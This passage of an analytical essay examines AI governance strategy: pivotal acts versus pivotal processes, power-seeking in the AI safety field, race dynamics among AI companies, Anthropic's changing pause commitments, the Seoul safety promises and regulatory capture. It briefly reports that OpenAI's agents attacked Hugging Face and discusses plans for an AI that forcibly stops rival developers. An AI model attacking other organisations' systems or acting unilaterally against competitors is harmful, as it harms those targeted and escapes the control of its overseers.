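Yudkowsky's later writing fits that guess. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that politicians have sometimes proved "a lot more sensible" than the libertarian books he grew up on led him to expect. People planning a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he replied that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a clause against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his reply may have influenced them.

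He now argues that only a law that applies everywhere can prevent extinction. He says unlawful force against one executive or company would fail because others would buy the chips and hire the researchers, and that it would also reduce public sympathy for the cause. He adds that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

This is consistent with what he wrote in 2022. His pivotal act depended on an aligned AI powerful enough to act everywhere, and he doubts that anyone can build one in time. A treaty could cover the whole world without such an AI.

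### Sharing the work

In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which distinguishes a pivotal outcome from the way people bring it about. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. One group could impose it in a single act, or many states and companies could each contribute a part in what Critch calls a pivotal process.

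Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. But some organisations could design the devices, others could build them, and each country could install them on its own territory. Critch thinks this would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece. It could also be easier, since the participants would not keep alarming everyone else or need to recruit people willing to break into other people's property. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage to coordinate in this way.

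Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and Critch had not said who would run the system or what would happen to countries that refused to join. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems warned that if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, acting on the alarm could be dangerous unless those countries had already agreed to it. The alarm might also be false.

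MIRI has since drafted a more specific treaty. As Yudkowsky summarises it, countries would gather the expensive specialised chips needed to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, and use them only under international supervision. He says countries that refused would get a clear warning, then diplomacy, and as a last resort a conventional military strike on the illegal data centre. This is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, because many states would carry it out by agreement. It is also frightening, as Yudkowsky had said any adequate plan would be, but it would threaten only those who broke a published rule.

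Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended discussing pivotal acts in an exchange below Critch's second post. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making it shameful to discuss pivotal acts. He argued that if there was even a 10% chance that humanity would need one, a taboo would leave it unprepared in those cases. He also thought that secret or hurried planning would be more dangerous than years of open debate, and that each extra organisation in a plan adds delays and possible failures, which could be fatal if less careful developers were close behind.

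Bensinger also distinguished two senses of "safer". American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the resulting shortage did far more harm. In the same way, a developer that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but the world may be more likely to end.

Another participant replied that thinking in terms of pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual change, such as a process that each year persuades another fifth of developers to take safety seriously. Bensinger estimated that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be a pivotal process. The other participant gave the same range for a planned pivotal act. They disagreed so much about the odds that the harms on Critch's list could not have settled the argument.

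### Seeking power and provoking resistance

A group can alarm outsiders without planning to use force. Richard Ngo argued in 2024, while working at OpenAI, that the AI safety field is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gives examples such as withholding research and models, raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to control how developers shape AI's values, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and recruiting students.

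Ngo thinks that advocates seek power more than most other campaigners do. They judge actions mainly by results, and gaining power is an obvious way to get results. They also concentrate on elites. Many are pessimistic about institutions too, believing that the rest of the world will not act until it is too late, so somebody needs a central plan. Ngo's description does not imply that advocates are selfish or even mistaken, since nobody achieves much without some power.

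Ngo expects society to resist such efforts. The backlash has included anger over unreleased models, the open-source movement, criticism of the field's reliance on billionaire donors, journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, and complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will follow.

Ngo thinks this wariness is often sensible. People who want power can usually find a good argument for having it, so outsiders look at who would gain. Even advocates with excellent motives and arguments should therefore expect suspicion.

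Ngo traces the cycle of control and backlash to advocates who feel personally responsible for ensuring that AI goes well and therefore see other people's freedom as a threat to their plan. Ngo advises giving up the idea that one's own plan must be sufficient, and making contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates. Ngo recommends informing the public, preventing any group from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. As the technology improves, more people will become concerned without anyone having to control them.

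This advice conflicts with the reasoning behind a pivotal act, which rules out any plan that would not be sufficient by itself. The better approach again depends on whether the wider world will cooperate. Ngo's list establishes that there was a backlash, but the essay offers no evidence that the backlash made advocates seek more control. MIRI, for one, turned to public persuasion and treaties instead.

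A later reviewer of Ngo's essay argued that polarisation had made the advice irrelevant. In the reviewer's view, American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue becomes partisan unless the country changes its voting system. Advocates need publicity to get laws passed, but publicity polarises the issue however cooperatively they behave.

Later events give the reviewer some support. *Have we already lost?* (2026) reports that key members of the US administration oppose AI safety, and that some call the field an attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulators. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that commentators made similar accusations when company leaders recently proposed coordinating to slow AI down. Alexander answers that many of those leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just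 as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control.

These accusations targeted proposals for joint action, so advocates will not escape suspicion by renouncing unilateral plans. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a complaint closer to Ngo's, that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That criticism is about things advocates could do differently.

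The issue has also not yet divided neatly along party lines. Yudkowsky and colleagues report praise for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from the entertainer Whoopi Goldberg and from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, held up a copy in Congress. A few endorsements cannot refute a theory about the electorate, but they suggest that polarisation is less automatic than the reviewer claims.

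Ngo now worries more about advocates avoiding conflict with AI companies. In comments from 2026, Ngo says that the field cannot reliably improve the world until it gets much better at handling adversaries. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) uses "pessimization" to mean a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. Ngo is not confident that advocates did harm by speeding up AI, but argues that people with this tendency should not be trusted with great power. This is consistent with the earlier advice, because someone can respect the public's wishes while confronting a company.

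### A national plan to win

Some argue that countries, as well as companies, should act alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* recommends that the United States race towards AGI as fast as possible for the next few years. According to Häggström, the report treats it as impossible that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back from a world-destroying project unless an obviously superior United States forced it to.

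Häggström admires Aschenbrenner's account of how people inside the leading companies see the future, but thinks his recommendations combine two errors: optimism about alignment, which makes a race look survivable, and extreme pessimism about agreement, which makes restraint look pointless. Häggström finds the reasons for both judgments inadequate and considers the combination especially dangerous. Someone pessimistic about both would at least hesitate to race, and someone optimistic about both would have little reason to race.

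Chinese leaders could read the report too. A plan to gain overwhelming superiority and then dictate terms gives a rival the same reasons to hurry that a company's plan to shut down its competitors gives those competitors. It also gives Chinese leaders evidence that American offers of mutual restraint are insincere. If they respond by racing, Aschenbrenner's forecast will look correct, although they might have raced anyway.

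Ngo, who knew Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thinks much of the reasoning behind the call for a race was that one "will happen anyway", so it might as well be slightly safer. He thinks Aschenbrenner told himself that calling for a race would help safety by bringing its ideas to more important people. Some advocates also considered an American victory safer because they had more influence in the United States than in China. Ngo considers this reasoning bad and self-deceptive, but stresses that Aschenbrenner was a central member of the safety field, having worked on OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team.

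If Ngo is right, Aschenbrenner, a safety advocate, called for a race partly because he had given up on preventing one. That would be the first step in a self-fulfilling belief, because his pessimism changed what he did. But the evidence is one acquaintance's interpretation, and Ngo admits he doesn't remember well what Aschenbrenner said when they discussed it.

Ngo does not think advocates can avoid this danger just by lobbying for caution. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes Ngo's list of strategies likely to repeat past mistakes, which includes trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. Officials who take superintelligence seriously may decide to build it first, as some of those who stayed out of policy work feared.

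### How large is the side effect?

Whether a solo plan helps depends on how much it harms cooperation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose joint action has a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe, and a solo plan would add an independent 5% chance. If preparing the solo plan had no side effects, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If the preparations alarmed other people and cut the chance of joint action to 4%, the total would be 8.8%, which is worse than the 10% from joint action alone. If they cut it only to 8%, the total would be 12.6%, which is better. The solo plan is worthwhile as long as the chance of joint action stays above about 5.3%, a little over half its original value.

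Whether the solo plan is worthwhile depends on how likely joint action was to succeed in the first place. If that chance was 40%, the solo plan does net harm once it reduces the chance below about 36.8%. If it was 3%, the solo plan is worthwhile even if it makes cooperation impossible, because its own chance of success is 5%. People can therefore agree with Critch about every harm he lists and still favour a pivotal act.

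Mistaken pessimism can also reinforce itself. Suppose the planners think joint action has a 3% chance of succeeding when it really has 10%. By their own figures, preparing to act alone cannot lower the total chance of success, so they go ahead. Their preparations cut the chance of joint action succeeding to 4%, close to the 3% they had assumed, and the total falls from 10% to 8.8%. Even without those preparations, though, joint action would probably have failed.

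The example favors the solo plan by assuming that its failure would do no harm. A developer that tried to use a badly aligned AI to stop its competitors might kill everyone, including those close to an agreement. The example also assumes that the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

Nobody has measured the side effect in practice. Critch's list consists of predictions, and Critch says the successful AI companies of 2022 had not adopted such plans, so there was no example to study. The backlash Ngo describes was a response to many other things, including secrecy, funding and proposals for regulation.

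Talking about pivotal acts does not seem to have made many policymakers unwilling to engage with AI safety advocates. Yudkowsky is closely associated with the idea, yet people drafting legislation have asked for his advice. Some people warned ControlAI about what *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) calls "downside risks", but more than a hundred British lawmakers have backed its campaign. Most of those lawmakers had probably never heard of pivotal acts, though, and they might react very differently to a company that was preparing one.

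Opponents have used even proposals for lawful force against the people who make them. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states enforcing a treaty should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He complains that opponents have since invented quotations in which he seems to call for bombing data centres in general, and that some present this as incitement to private violence. A company with a secret plan to use force could not cite a treaty in its defence.

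The atomic bomb is the closest historical precedent for the national version. The secret American project helped provoke a Soviet one while the two countries were still allies, even though nobody had announced a plan to dominate the Soviet Union. But Stalin had many other reasons to distrust the United States, so nobody can say how much the project reduced cooperation.

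## Have AI companies' doubts about others shaped the race and their own promises?

The physicists who wanted an American atomic bomb feared that someone worse would build one first. Founders of the leading AI companies have reasoned the same way about AI.

### Getting there before someone worse

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman also promised to support all regulation, so he had not lost all faith in government. He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December, and Musk's later lawsuit against the company made the email public.

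The founders soon distrusted each other too. In another email from the lawsuit, sent in September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. They objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him create one himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

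To help prevent a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. But a company that distrusts all its rivals will never decide that any of them qualifies.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The public evidence of their motives is less direct than Altman's email. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere. These remarks suggest he distrusted OpenAI's leadership, but they don't show that he founded Anthropic because he expected OpenAI to cause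 a disaster.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more hopeful reason. He thought a careful company could start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

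The belief behind OpenAI's founding was probably not self-fulfilling. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had the money and computers to build on it. Powerful AI would probably have come without OpenAI. But the belief added a competitor to the race and may have led to the technology arriving sooner.

### ChatGPT and the other safety teams

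Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that safety-minded researchers did much of the work that started the race in language models. Amodei led OpenAI's push to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and one of his arguments was that safety research needed stronger models. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who supported the push, then moved to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to such models. According to a history by Sebastian Mallaby that Ngo quotes, Irving warned his new colleagues that they had to catch up. In 2020 he and a colleague started work on DeepMind's first large language model.

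Ngo's main example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Several safety researchers had joined that project, apparently persuaded that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo does not clearly remember how the team justified launching ChatGPT, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The other companies most likely to do so also employed researchers who worried about AI and justified their own work the same way. Ngo calls this "a colossal coordination failure within the community".

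Each company could be right about its own choice and still contribute to a bad result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies with safety-minded staff each have an 80% chance of launching a chatbot within a year, and the rest of the world has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that somebody launches one is 99.4%. If one company holds back, the probability falls only to 97.2%, so its staff can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve almost nothing. If all three hold back, it falls to 30%.

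The strength of Ngo's argument depends on that last figure, which nobody knows. If other developers would have launched something similar within months, the three companies could have gained little time even by acting together. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its model Claude before ChatGPT came out, but OpenAI launched anyway, which supports the forecast that someone else would do it. But OpenAI also employed people who feared AI, and they might have been easier to persuade than strangers.

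Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has defended the research that Ngo blames. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that OpenAI's own tests found that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a model over 100 times larger that was trained without it. He also points to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which lacked RLHF and often behaved bizarrely.

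Christiano also argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest once they saw what it could do, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later. Ngo thinks this kind of argument can excuse almost anything. Safety researchers have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would slow AI down later. If they speed up everything, no bottleneck remains. This is a good reason to distrust the argument in general, but it doesn't settle how much RLHF mattered. Christiano also seems to have been less keen on the race than his colleagues, since Ngo understands that he opposed the push for larger models inside OpenAI.

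Ngo suggests that people in this position should assume they are choosing for many others as well as themselves. In the example above, a company's staff would then compare 99.4% with 30% rather than with 97.2%. That is sensible if the others reason the same way, but a company that holds back while everyone else goes ahead achieves very little.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, in an attempt to give one company's restraint more effect. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third in detail but left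 the higher ones largely undefined.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules, which might then become law. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It did not expect to meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. The original promise therefore relied on institutions responding in time.

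Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed for the possibility that other developers would be less careful. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any leading developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

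Some of the hopes came true. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous requests about biology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and say these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's voluntary promise can evidently influence both competitors and lawmakers. But Anthropic says governments began to require companies to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and that is a much smaller burden than pausing.

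### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards but moves some of the harder requirements into the second group, including security strong enough to stop most governments' hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks its models pose.

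Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research, which Anthropic concludes could leave the world less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise because of a forecast about its competitors.

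Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected the thresholds to be clear, but its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove that they could help anyone build a weapon. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic therefore had only weak evidence to show governments, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth anyway. It also cited a RAND report's finding that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

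Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on recent politics. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and says the poor outlook for regulation was already well known by 2026. He mainly objected that the policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause lasting years, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

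Karnofsky's argument still depends on pessimism about others. He says a pause might make sense if Anthropic could rely on the rest of the industry to pause too, or if there were strong political will to slow AI down. But he believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that politicians would regard it as a false alarm because Anthropic could not yet prove the danger. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

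In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

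Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when companies know little about each other. If two evenly matched companies can't tell how careful the other is, both keep strict safeguards under the old rule, because neither has evidence that would justify relaxing them. Under the new rule neither adopts strict safeguards, because neither has evidence that would require it to, and each can truthfully say it has seen no sign of restraint from the other.

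This is the most direct way the new policy could make pessimism self-fulfilling. Better evidence would help, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some of it. But if there is a careless third company, both rules would have much the same result.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment, but many object to how the company had described it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, once rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from this impression, and that breaking the promise will make it harder for companies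 and governments to trust one another. He would still rather Anthropic abandon the promise openly now than silently later.

He also warns that "endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences". A commenter he quotes expands on this complaint, arguing that Anthropic speaks of political will as something that either exists or doesn't, when the head of a leading AI company can help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. The commenter says that Amodei instead often opens his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. On this view, Anthropic has helped produce the political climate it cites as a reason for changing its policy.

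Williams and Freund were also worried at first, mainly because the change seemed to make Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that people would be less alarmed by a report admitting a model was dangerous if the company released it anyway. They came to see the change more favourably because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new risk reports. But they say that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

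In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the law to require testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month Anthropic also said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But it would not pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that doing so would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries, each able to check on the others. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

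### Slowing down alone after all

Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May. In the first revision, on 2 April, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it has since used some of that freedom.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow down. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because it could leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others did, but that limiting the pace of progress required coordination.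 OpenAI followed with its own evaluators two months later. That fits Amodei's theory that competitors copy good practices, though other pressures were pushing OpenAI the same way.

On 30 November Anthropic went further. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), it has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted this, and that the time had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

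Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only about two weeks by itself. The difference shows roughly how much competition shortens the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the shorter period. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

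These steps weaken the claim that competition prevents an AI company from slowing down. Shares in newly listed Anthropic were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading proves little. But a delay of about six weeks is too short to test the fear behind version 3.0, that a company which stops for long enough will lose its influence to less careful ones. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Whether this delay qualifies depends largely on what happens in January.

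### An accurate forecast or a lost example?

Yudkowsky and others correctly predicted that Anthropic's promise would not survive competitive pressure, and there is little sign that they helped cause its withdrawal. Disbelief can weaken a promise, because a company loses nothing by breaking one that nobody took seriously. But many people took this one seriously, and Anthropic still withdrew it.

Anthropic's forecast that other companies would not hold back, and that governments would not make them, is harder to judge. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That supports the forecast, because OpenAI acted ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment. But Anthropic's retreat could also make the forecast more likely to come true. Karnofsky has observed that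 governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the early commitments were meant to make such rules more likely to become law. He blames their failure on changing politics, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years ahead.

No company ever paused under such a policy, so lawmakers have lost the precedent of a promise to pause, which is weaker than the precedent of an actual pause. They can still copy the safeguards that Anthropic put into practice, which remain in place. Some may even find the retreat useful as evidence that voluntary promises are not enough. One reader of Mowshowitz's article drew that conclusion.

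Anthropic's forecast could have been right and its retreat could still have done damage, so the useful evidence is what changed after February 2026. If other companies weakened their own commitments and cited Anthropic, or if legislators dropped a requirement to pause because even Anthropic had found it unworkable, the retreat helped cause what Anthropic feared. If companies that had promised to pause were already backing away at the same rate, and legislators had never seriously considered such a requirement, Anthropic mostly predicted the outcome correctly. If any competitor slows down in response to Anthropic's current delay, Anthropic was too pessimistic about what one company can achieve.

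Distrust may also never have been the real reason, and Anthropic would have found some other argument for continuing to build. This can be tested, because its policy still says it will delay if its own precautions fall short while strong evidence shows that all its closest competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. If it carries on anyway, its doubts about others were an excuse, but if it stops, they were a real obstacle, and giving companies better evidence about each other could slow the race.

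## Does optimism about governance invite complacency and capture?

Anthropic's promise to pause relied on governments seeing the danger in time, so the company's retreat from it partly reflects misplaced hope. Optimism about institutions could weaken oversight through complacency or capture. Complacency occurs when people expect institutions to cope and stop pressing them. Capture may follow when people expect cooperation with an AI company to work, then come to depend on it for jobs, money or access until they no longer check it. Unlike complacent advocates, captured ones may still work very hard, but in the company's interest.

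### Confidence that defeats itself

Complacency reverses the earlier arithmetic, in which people worked harder for an institution the likelier they thought it was to succeed. Suppose instead (the numbers are again invented) that they relax as their confidence grows, so that

chance of success = 0.60 − 0.50 × (believed chance of success).

If everyone is certain of success, the chance of success is only 10%, but if everyone expects failure, they work so hard that it rises to 60%. People's response to each forecast makes it wrong, and only a belief of 40% matches the chance it produces. If people start out certain of success and keep revising their belief to match the true chance, their belief goes from 100% to 10%, then 55%, 32.5% and about 44%, approaching 40%.

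Someone who thinks a treaty is hopeless and someone who thinks it is certain have the same reason not to work on it, because neither expects their work to change the result. People are likely to work hardest when they think the outcome is undecided.

Complacency also corrects itself only if people can see the institution failing. If a company's promise is so vague that nobody can tell when the company has broken it, the public may stay confident for years.

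### The Seoul promises

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks its models might pose, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

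The easiest promise to check is that each company would publish a safety framework, a document setting out these thresholds and procedures. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not kept this promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework that covers only AI running on its devices.

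Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework. The summit can account for at most nine of these, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the end of that month.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled that many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. New laws increasingly require companies to report on these frameworks, so regulators may end up enforcing commitments that rule out very little.

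No one yet knows how many companies would keep the promise to stop, and Anthropic has since dropped its own version from its policy.

This is a poor record, but it is evidence of complacency only if people pressed governments less because they trusted the companies. At least one prominent supporter, the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, welcomed the Seoul promises and in the same statement called for formal regulation to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Advocates can treat a voluntary promise as a first step and keep asking for a law.

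A government body can also give people false confidence. David Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI and advises officials, before leaving in early 2024. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", and suggested that they are inadequate to the danger. His new organisation, Evitable, wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and he thinks the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

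Krueger complains that the methods fall far short of the problem, but Mattila does not report him saying that companies had captured the institute. He is also not pessimistic about governments in general, since his proposals depend on the American and Chinese governments enforcing them. But if he is right about the methods, the institute could do harm by reassuring people. Voters who hear that government scientists are testing the models may assume that somebody would stop a dangerous one.

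### Capture and its critics

In 1892, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, saw the value of that kind of reassurance. A railway president was considering seeking the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had recently created to supervise American railways. Olney advised against it, writing that the Commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising almost in name only. He also predicted that it would lean further towards the railways' view over time.

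In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a general theory. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain, Stigler treated regulation as a product that people make and trade like any other. An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as rules that keep out new competitors, and it can offer politicians votes and money in return. The public has much more at stake in total, but each person has too little at stake to organise. On this theory, an industry will usually come to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

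AI regulation looks especially vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the field's rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies and how much more those companies know than their regulators. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies the officials want to regulate.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think people diagnose it far too readily. Scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railways captured the Commission, when it shows only that one interested observer expected them to. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard them arguing a few days earlier, which is a good reason to investigate him but not proof that he did it.

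Some famous cases of alleged regulatory capture have not held up under investigation. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers assumed that existing stations had secretly arranged this to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that there is essentially no evidence for this. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception clear.

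Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where it doesn't. If a rule brings benefits *B*, costs *K* and loses *C* because of industry influence, its net value is *B* − *K* − *C*. With invented figures of 100 for *B* and 60 for *K*, a *C* of 25 leaves the rule worth 15, so the public would lose by scrapping it. If *C* is 50, the rule is worth −10 and the public would be better off without it, unless someone can repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

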